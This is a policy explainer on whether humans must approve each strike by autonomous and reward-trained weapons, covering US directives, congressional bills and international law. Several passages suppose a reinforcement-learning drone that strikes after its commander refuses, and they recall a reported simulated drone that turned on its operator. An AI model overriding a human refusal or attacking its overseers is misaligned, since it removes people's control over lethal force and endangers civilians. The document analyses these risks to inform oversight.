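# Human authorisation of lethal force and weapons trained on reward

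## What is a human in the loop of a weapon, and what is a reward-driven system?

Human authorisation of lethal force means that a person approves a strike before a weapon carries it out. Some rules and proposals for weapons require this, while others ask for something looser, such as human judgment over the use of force. Neither was hard to satisfy when a soldier aimed every shot. But since the Second World War, some weapons have partly guided themselves to their targets. The American Mk-24 torpedo, which entered combat in May 1943, homed in on the sound of German submarines, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

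Software has since taken over more of the work, and engineers can now train software instead of writing it line by line. They let a system try actions, usually in simulation, give the results a score, called the reward, and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they train a weapon this way and reward it for destroying targets but not for holding fire, will it hold fire when an operator says no? This question did not arise for the torpedo.

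### One strike, step by step

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy an air-defence site: a radar vehicle, two missile launchers and a command truck, somewhere in a few square miles of woodland. (A much-repeated story from 2023, about a simulated drone that turned on its own operator, has the same setting.) Military writers call the steps from finding a target to striking it an engagement sequence or, less politely, a kill chain. For this drone the steps are:

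1. Detect: the drone's receiver picks up radar pulses, and its camera turns towards them.
2. Identify: software compares the pulses and the picture with known equipment and reports an air-defence radar.
3. Track: the software keeps hold of the vehicle's position while the drone circles.
4. Select: one of the four vehicles becomes the target. Here it is the radar, because the launchers are blind without it.
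5. Authorise: the commander looks at the picture and the map and says yes or no.
6. Release: the drone launches its missile.
7. Assess: the camera shows what the missile hit. If the radar still works, the sequence may start again.

Step 5 is included because people want it. It is the only step up to the launch that the strike does not physically need, since a missile can fly without anyone's consent.

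The commander can take part in the sequence in several ways. She may hold an approval, so that the missile can't launch until she says yes. A point that requires this approval is called a go/no-go gate. She may instead hold a veto, so that the drone goes from selecting a target to releasing the missile by itself after, say, ten seconds unless she presses a button to stop it. Or she may only watch. She mostly watches during steps 1 to 3 anyway, though an attentive officer can correct a bad identification, and after the launch she can only watch unless the missile can take an abort command.

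In practice "the human" is usually several people. A typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A pilot flies, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to engage. The crew needs a continuous radio link to the drone. If jamming, hills or distance cut it, most such drones crash or drift off course, which is a large part of the reason for moving the steps into the drone's own computer.

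### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot strike until they approve that strike. A human is on the loop if the weapon strikes by itself while they watch and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop if the weapon strikes by itself and nobody can intervene. The commander with the approval button is in the loop, but she would be on the loop if the weapon struck by itself unless she stopped it within ten seconds.

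The on-the-loop arrangement has a long history in air defence. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, and Aegis, its counterpart on Navy ships, date from the 1980s and have automatic modes for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators, according to CNAS. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used "on the loop" for weapons of this kind, which must fire faster than a person can react. The human can stop only the shots that such a weapon has not yet fired, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*.

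Governments mostly use a different pair of terms, autonomous and semi-autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and rank potential targets, steer the munition and even time the shot.

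So the drone is semi-autonomous if the commander sends it to hit one particular radar, even if nobody communicates with it again, and autonomous if she sends it to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in the woodland. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as a given formation of tanks, and not a model of tank. Diplomats have made much the same distinction. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a group of targets that the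 attackers have themselves determined from a class of targets within which the system chooses.

The United States once developed a weapon close to the second version of the drone. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a loitering weapon for finding mobile ballistic-missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let a human confirm each target, but it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to attack.

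The two vocabularies do not match exactly. The CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group, although no human approved any particular vehicle. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on what its owners intend it to do, so it includes homing missiles whose crews rely on tactics and procedure to keep unchosen targets out of the seeker's view. The chair of the UN group insisted on judging a weapon by what it can do, whatever the purpose of its design. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

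A recent strike is hard to place in these categories. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that software on board then picked the object to hit, believed to be propane tanks. If the operators had already chosen the station as the target, the software only picked an aiming point on it, but if they had chosen only a place to look, the software selected the target. The evidence consists of wreckage and the assessments of Ukrainian officials and specialists, without Russian confirmation, and does not settle which happened.

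Cases like these have made some writers impatient with the loop terms. Outlook India points out that they are not agreed legal classes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop using them to evaluate AI, because what matters is how, and how far, humans keep control of a process, not where they sit in relation to a decision. The CBU-105 gives some support to this view. Still, the loop terms describe well what a weapon does by default.

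### When the human says nothing

An approval rule and a veto rule give the same result whenever the human answers in time. They come apart when no answer arrives.

| The human's response | Approval rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | weapon fires | weapon fires |
| No | weapon holds | weapon holds |
| Silence | weapon holds | weapon fires |

Silence is fairly common in war, because jamming cuts the link, the operator is looking at another screen, or the ten seconds run out while she is still reading. As an invented example, suppose the drone's software proposes 100 strikes, of which the commander would approve 80 and refuse 20, and jamming blocks one reply in ten regardless of its content. Under the approval rule, 72 strikes go ahead, all with her consent, and 8 that she wanted do not. Under the veto rule, 82 go ahead, including 2 that she tried to stop. If the link fails altogether,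 no strikes go ahead under the approval rule, while all 100 go ahead under the veto rule, including the 20 she would have refused.

The crew of a ship under missile attack may reasonably accept those odds, since they could lose the ship if a shot misses. The trade-off seems different for a drone hunting a radar in a wood. Yet the operator's screen can look almost the same in both cases, with the same picture and map and a button.

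### Learning from reward

Engineers have three rather different ways of getting a weapon's software to behave as they want.

The oldest way to make a weapon autonomous is to write its rules by hand. In LOCAAS, for example, the software compared what the sensors picked up with a library of approved target signatures, and the weapon attacked only if there was a match. An engineer wrote that condition, and another engineer can read and check it. Plenty of autonomy needs only rules like this, and an explainer from Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI.

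Hand-written rules are bad at describing what a radar vehicle looks like from above, half under a tree, so engineers train an image classifier instead. People label many thousands of pictures ("radar", "lorry", "bus"), and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier can be very good or oddly brittle, but it only produces labels and takes no actions. Ordinary classifier training also takes no account of what happens after a label is produced. The software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage appeared to do visual recognition, and nothing in Outlook India's account suggests that it was trained on reward.

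Reinforcement learning trains a system to act. At each moment the system receives an observation, which for the drone might be its position, its fuel, the camera picture and the last message from the commander. It then takes an action: turn, climb, ask for approval, launch. From time to time the training process hands back a reward, which is just a number. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values to raise the total reward over time, which engineers often write as

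G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

Suppose the designers give the drone 100 points for destroying the radar and take away 1 point for each minute of flight. The direct route takes 10 minutes, and on it the defences shoot down half the drones just before they can launch their weapons. A detour takes 30 minutes, and nine drones in ten get through. Ignoring γ, the direct route earns 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 points on average, and the detour earns 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. Over thousands of simulated flights, training makes the system more likely to take the detour, though nobody wrote a rule about going round or programmed in what air defences are for. Because the score covers the whole flight, training can favour a move that loses points now and earns them only much later.

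The designers set the points and left training to find whatever behaviour scores well. This makes the method attractive, but it also creates the problem with refusals. The policy receives a commander's "no" as one more observation, and what it does next depends on how training shaped its response to such messages.

"Reward-driven" is shorthand for this training history and does not imply that the drone wants reward. In the field, its policy will often be fixed and it will receive no reward, so it behaves as training shaped it. A weapon may also combine several methods. The same drone could identify vehicles with a classifier, fly on a policy trained by reward, and arm its missile according to hand-written rules.

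### From software to explosion

A policy is only arithmetic, and it cannot hurt anyone without an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical effect. Examples include the motor that moves a fin and the electromagnet that opens a hook.

The firing mechanism is everything between the command to fire and the explosion. On the example drone, it consists of the computer that accepts a release command, the circuit that powers the launcher, the igniter that starts the missile's motor, and, inside the missile, the safety device that keeps the warhead inert until it is well clear of the drone and the fuze that detonates it. An interlock is a separate device or program that blocks release unless set conditions are met, such as a valid approval. Engineers can put interlocks at several points in this mechanism. The firing mechanism is harder to isolate on a one-way attack drone because the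 drone is itself the munition. "Release" is the final dive, which the drone enters using the same fins that steer it in normal flight.

The software that picks the target need not be on the drone. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to command software that selects targets and directs other machines to strike them. A learned system in a command post might have no actuators and act only by sending orders to drones.

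### Three separate questions

Whether a rule requires human approval depends on its text, and people get this wrong. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that officials and commentators often cite an American human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

Whether the machine obeys a refusal is a question about training and wiring. No wording in a directive will keep a circuit open.

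Whether the human has thought through her approval depends on her and her circumstances. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, held that operators must make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the strike is lawful. They added that the weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained.

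A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. The commander could work under a strict approval rule while the drone's software launches without her approval. The drone could obey every refusal, but she might never refuse because she has only four seconds and a blurred picture. Or she could refuse after careful thought and the drone could hold its fire, even though no regulation required her approval.

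## Do United States rules require a human to authorise each lethal strike?

United States rules do not require a human to authorise each lethal strike with conventional weapons. The main rule on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires only that weapons allow for human judgment. Commanders can still demand approval of each strike in a particular operation through the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may fire, but the directive does not oblige them to.

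Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 differently. A Defense Department official claimed in a mid-2026 NOTUS article, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The words "in the loop" do not appear in the directive's provisions or glossary.

### What the directive requires

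The U.S. Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The new version kept the core requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

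The glossary defines "fielding" and "operating state" but not "appropriate". Judgment over the use of force also need not be about a particular target. Suppose the commander from the earlier example studies the woodland, satisfies herself that no civilians are there, and sends the drone to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in the next hour. She has exercised judgment over the use of force, but because "appropriate" is undefined, it is unclear whether she has exercised enough.

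The directive cannot require human approval for every strike, because it provides for autonomous weapons and sets up a procedure to review them. It defines these as weapons that strike without further input from an operator. The directive comes closer to requiring approval for semi-autonomous weapons, but the operator may choose the target long before the shot, and one choice may cover many strikes, as with the CBU-105.

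One provision resembles an order to hold fire. Designers must make the weapon complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. So if the radar drives out of the woodland, the drone should not follow it and fire. But within the woodland and the hour, the drone may strike without further instruction from the commander.

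The directive also recognises that holding fire can be a failure. It requires designers to minimise failures, by which it means reducing unintended strikes to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not eliminating the risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a missile defence, but it means that a designer who makes a drone more cautious cannot claim that the directive always favours caution.

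### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons escape review

The directive's main safeguard is senior officials' review of the weapon rather than of each strike. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon in two reviews, one before formal development and one before the forces receive it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

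At the first review they verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, the controls, doctrine and operator training must have been shown to work in combination, and trained operators must be able to understand the screen and switch functions on and off.

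Three kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is operator-supervised autonomous weapons that target only equipment, not people, and defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone. For bases and crewed ships or vehicles, the exemption covers only defence against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. The third is autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

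| Weapon | Does it need senior review? | Must a human approve each strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone sent to destroy one particular radar | No | No, but an operator must select the radar |
| Drone sent to destroy any air-defence radar in an area | Yes, twice | No |
| Supervised system shooting down missiles aimed at its own crewed ship | No | No |
| Autonomous gun that selects people as targets | Yes, twice | No |

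In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in it. The duty to allow human judgment, set out in a different paragraph, still applies, but the waiver removes the review in which senior officials check whether the designers have met it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, criticised the reissued directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

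According to Lawfare, a website on national-security law, some Pentagon leaders had instead seen the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons, and the officials who rewrote it mainly wanted to make it clearer. If so, the review may have restrained the department partly because people misunderstood it.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for learned software in a command post, because whether the directive covers it probably depends on whether officials count it as part of the weapon system it directs.

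### The stricter rule for nuclear weapons

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment is not qualified by the word "appropriate", so a reader can tell what would break it.

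It is less clear whether the commitment still applies. A posture review states one administration's policy, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. The Biden administration repeated the commitment in its 2024 guidance on AI in national security, but President Trump revoked that guidance and the memorandum behind it in June 2026. The public text that replaced them does not mention nuclear launch. The revocation did not extend to the posture review, but it removed one of the documents that stated the commitment.

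The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban is narrower in one respect than the 2022 commitment, which also covered actions that inform the president's decision. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

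### The update that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the updated directive, and it requires the secretary to review the directive every year after that.

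No updated text seems to have become public by early December 2026. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. The 2023 version was cleared for public release, so a secret replacement would break with that precedent, though the Pentagon quietly revised another important document that same year. Until a new text appears, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 version.

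The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must fit the administration's policy of faster adoption. The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition does not require approval before a strike. A commander who can stop the drone within ten seconds meets it, and arguably a commander who can only ground the other drones after the first has hit a bus meets it too.

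The directive may soon apply to many more weapons. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, an Autonomous Warfare Command, with an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's assurance

The Pentagon's doctrine on joint targeting sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. Officials approved a new version in April 2026 without telling the public, and Bloomberg News obtained it and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls on the loop. The chapter also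 raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, makes commanders responsible for following the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply.

A Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

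The doctrine and the statement can both be accurate, because the chapter is about the future and the statement is about the present. The statement is also weaker than it seems, because it doesn't specify which decisions are critical. If the critical decision is to send the drone into the woodland, a human has made it, even if the drone then attacks whichever radar it finds. The second claim, that AI does not select or strike, is stronger and could be false. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes, so the claim holds only if the official did not count their older software as AI, or meant something narrower by "select". A press statement is also weak evidence of a rule. The department could abandon the practice without breaking Directive 3000.09, as long as the new weapons passed their reviews.

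### Can a supplier insist on human approval?

If the government's rules do not require human approval, a company might try to require it by contract. This was part of a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The military was using Anthropic's models on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. NDTV reports that the company said the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

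Better test results could answer the first claim, but no amount of reliability would satisfy the second, which is an approval rule stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09.

The government set out its side in NSPM-11. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The government's reasons are that troops need tools that will work at critical moments and that decisions belong to the constitutional chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their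 products.

That reading may be somewhat broader than the text. A company that can switch off a model in the middle of a battle plainly has the power that the memorandum forbids. A promise in a contract does not give a company that power, because the army can break the promise and argue about it afterwards. But the memorandum leaves agencies wide discretion over what counts as a pattern of bad conduct, so a supplier with much to lose would be unwise to rely on this distinction.

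The government has a good argument that it should make the decision rather than a software company, because voters can remove a president. Its argument is weaker on reliability, where the maker may well know more than the buyer. The hardware can accommodate both concerns. An interlock that blocks a launch until an American commander approves it leaves the decision with the chain of command, and would violate the memorandum only if the supplier kept some control over the interlock.

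### What Congress has proposed

The Senate committee's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would turn much of the directive into law. It would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write the existing review process into statute. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

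According to the Arms Control Association, it does require that human operators be able to supervise the system, intervene in it or terminate its operation, and that fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control. The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The department would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

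These are the features of a weapon with a human on the loop. None of them requires a human to approve a strike before the weapon fires. But the list could still be stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch. Read literally, a duty to allow supervision and intervention would rule out a weapon like LOCAAS flying without a data link. The effect would depend on whether officials applied the duty throughout the flight or only until launch. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was hardly trying to keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield.

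The bill is not law. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the law firm briefing *Defense Readout* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against. Staff of the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise, which Congress had not finished by 28 November, according to the newspaper column *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026).

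If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will lead the work on new ones. The human-judgment provisions might still survive, because they largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Flexible wording or a binding rule?

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. There is a good case for this, because the word "appropriate" can cover both a ship under missile attack and a drone hunting a radar, though usually only the drone's commander has time to approve each shot. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after it is written.

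A standard this flexible is hard to violate. If a programme office decides that one human judgment per mission is appropriate for a weapon that may strike 20 vehicles, a critic can point to nothing in the directive that shows the office is wrong. Three senior officials might object, but they answer to the same secretary who wants the weapon, and one of their colleagues can ask for a waiver. The department can also rewrite the standard by itself, and it has already received orders to do so.

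Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions in the Senate bill, argues for a legal limit because lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Ruben Gallego worries that taking humans out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war. His argument supports requiring a human in the decision even if the machines are excellent, but it is harder to test than Gillibrand's.

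Horowitz is fairly relaxed about a new directive because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would also like Congress to pass a law that makes the human central to the decision to use force. This combination is reasonable because Congress could settle who decides to use force and leave the engineering to the department.

The missile-defence example is a good objection to requiring approval for every strike by every weapon, but a weak one to requiring approval by default. The directive already waives senior review for supervised weapons that target equipment to defend ships and bases. Congress could exempt the same weapons and require approval for all others. The military disadvantage is that jamming would then stop some strikes that a commander wanted. Someone who accepts DiNapoli's view that control of the whole process matters more than the human's position in it might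 prefer strict limits on area, time and type of target. But those limits would still let the drone attack a radar if its commander changed her mind and her message did not get through.

### What the rules contain about training by reward

Nothing in Directive 3000.09 stops designers from rewarding a drone for destroying the radar without also rewarding it for holding fire when the commander refuses to authorise the strike. The directive does not address reward, and its references to training are about training people.

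A few provisions come close to addressing how a weapon is rewarded in training. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive makes binding on these weapons, require relevant personnel to understand how developers built a system, and require its methods and data sources to be auditable. A determined reviewer could use that to demand the reward function, the formula that sets the points. Tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, which would help them correct a drone once they noticed it ignoring refusals. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, but it is unclear whether retraining the same network with different points would count as such a change. The directive's required tests, which include a search for unanticipated behaviour, might also catch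 the problem.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be steerable, meaning that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives". Reward training does this, so a drone that its designers have successfully trained to hunt radars meets the definition, even if obeying a human's refusal to authorise a strike was never among the objectives.

The Senate bill, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would mostly help to establish what a weapon has already done. Records of target selection and a repository of unintended behaviour would help an investigator find out that a drone had fired after permission was refused. The listed duties do not cover what the designers rewarded during training. The targeting doctrine, in Bloomberg's account, includes general cautions about AI but nothing on how developers should train it.

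Pentagon projects apply even the existing guidance on AI unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons and some at an early stage. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, and most of the teams had taken at least some first steps. As of February 2026, the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

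## What does international law require, and what are states negotiating?

No treaty expressly requires a human to approve each strike by a conventional weapon. The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) governs attacks with any weapon. Some lawyers think it implicitly requires a human to decide on each attack, while others think it governs what happens to civilians and leaves the method to the attacker. Governments have discussed the question in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

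### The rules on attacks

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Türkiye never joined it, though the United States accepts the basic rules below as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at military targets. In the commander's woodland, they may attack the radar vehicle but not a forester's lorry. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If the radar is parked beside a farmhouse with a family inside, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to the family against the military advantage of hitting the radar, and the treaty gives no formula for doing so.

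Article 57 sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel is the part most relevant to refusals. If the commander sees children on the farm track and sends a "no", the attack ought to stop. The treaty does not require every weapon to accept a late refusal, and nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired. But a drone that circles for an hour and then attacks despite her refusal is harder to excuse, because the commander could have chosen a weapon she could stop.

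### Must a person judge each attack?

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, splits the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether this kind of object is a military target in law, and confirm that the particular object is of that kind. The last task is essential because an attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets but mistake an ice-cream van, in Sari's example, for one.

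His analysis supplies the best argument for a human decision about each attack, although he rejects that conclusion. Article 57 puts the duty on people, and the duty concerns a specific object. If the commander sends the drone to find any air-defence radar, she has no specific object to assess at launch and cannot weigh the harm around a target whose position she does not know. Someone has to assess the target and weigh that harm after the drone selects it and before it fires. If only people can make legal judgments, a person must approve or reject each attack at that point. The argument is especially strong for proportionality, because weighing a family's lives against the destruction of a radar is a value judgment, and a court can punish a reckless commander but not a drone.

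The trouble is that this would outlaw every weapon that selects its own targets unless a human confirmed each target. That could include the automatic mode of Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted, according to Sari (2026) in the working paper behind his post. A few commentators accept this result, but the states drafting new rules do not, since they want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

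The opposite reading starts from the same article, which requires people to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not require them to look at it themselves. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is an example. It circles over an area, compares radar signals with a library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. People decided beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon gathers the information, checks the match and picks the emitter. If it makes fewer mistakes than a tired officer with a blurred picture, requiring the officer to verify targets will kill more of the civilians the law exists to protect. The people who launch the weapon are still responsible for relying on it.

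Sari takes this view but makes a large concession on proportionality, reporting wide agreement that current systems cannot judge it. A weapon could instead return the decision to an operator, or call off the attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property, though it would then have to pass up many targets. He calls the first option operationally self-defeating. That seems right for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but too hasty for a drone that can keep circling while its commander looks at the images.

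The second reading fits the treaty's treatment of verification better. So the law probably does not require a human to approve every strike, but it does require people who delegate verification to a machine to have good grounds for thinking it will verify targets properly. Where civilians may be near the target, the people delegating will often lack such grounds today unless a person checks first.

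### The Red Cross position and "meaningful human control"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, takes a position between these readings. It holds that humans must make the legal determinations but may make them when they activate the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of its operation, will be lawful.

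Sari objects that there is no particular target to verify when the weapon is activated. The ICRC also insists that attackers keep checking during an attack, but once an autonomous weapon is on its way, the machine may be the only one able to check. Sari's objection weakens the theory more than the practical advice. A commander who knows that a wood will stay empty of civilians for the next hour may not need to know which radar the drone will find there.

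The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk of unlawful harm to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could end up using these weapons.

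The ICRC would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus is a military target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC would also limit how long, where and in what situations these weapons operate.

Even the rules the Red Cross asks for would not require human approval of every strike. The commander could still send her drone to search for and attack any air-defence radar in an empty wood for an hour.

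Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed legal meaning. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, as well as those that target people. Horowitz and Scharre's version, which includes informed operators and tested weapons, is one attempt to define the phrase. Requiring human authorisation before each strike could provide control, and so could tight limits on area and time. But because those limits are fixed at launch, only the authorisation requirement gives a commander who changes her mind another chance to refuse.

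Diplomats have mostly replaced the term "meaningful human control" with other wording. The UN disarmament office's programme for the September talks lists a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026). The June draft called for human judgment and control at a level appropriate to the context and the weapon, which is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". Delegations complained that this was vague. Sari would rather leave the concept open than adopt a shallow definition. That may suit lawyers, but it gives engineers very little guidance on what to build.

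### What "unpredictable" means for learned behaviour

Humanitarian law already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC urged states to keep a ban on using autonomous weapons when people can't anticipate and limit their effects in an attack. Learned software makes it harder to judge whether people can do this, because nobody can reliably work out from a trained network's values what it will do with an input unlike anything in its training. A network with fixed values will still usually give the same output for the same input. The hand-written matching rule in LOCAAS was easier to inspect.

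Designers can test the network instead, which gives them averages. Suppose the drone flies 10,000 simulated missions and attacks the wrong vehicle in 20 of them, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. Only 200 of the missions have wet roads, where reflections make a milk tanker look like a radar vehicle, and all 20 errors happen in those missions. The error rate is 10 per cent on wet roads and zero on dry ones. A commander who launches on a rainy night expecting an error rate of 0.2 per cent has not anticipated the weapon's effects, and she may have no way of knowing that rain matters.

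Each action taken by a policy trained with reinforcement learning changes what it observes next, so one odd turn can take the drone into a situation that the designers never simulated. A refusal can also be an unfamiliar input. If every refusal in training arrived while the drone was circling, its record there is weak evidence that it will pull up when refused during the final dive. If the software keeps learning after delivery, the tests were done on an earlier version of the weapon.

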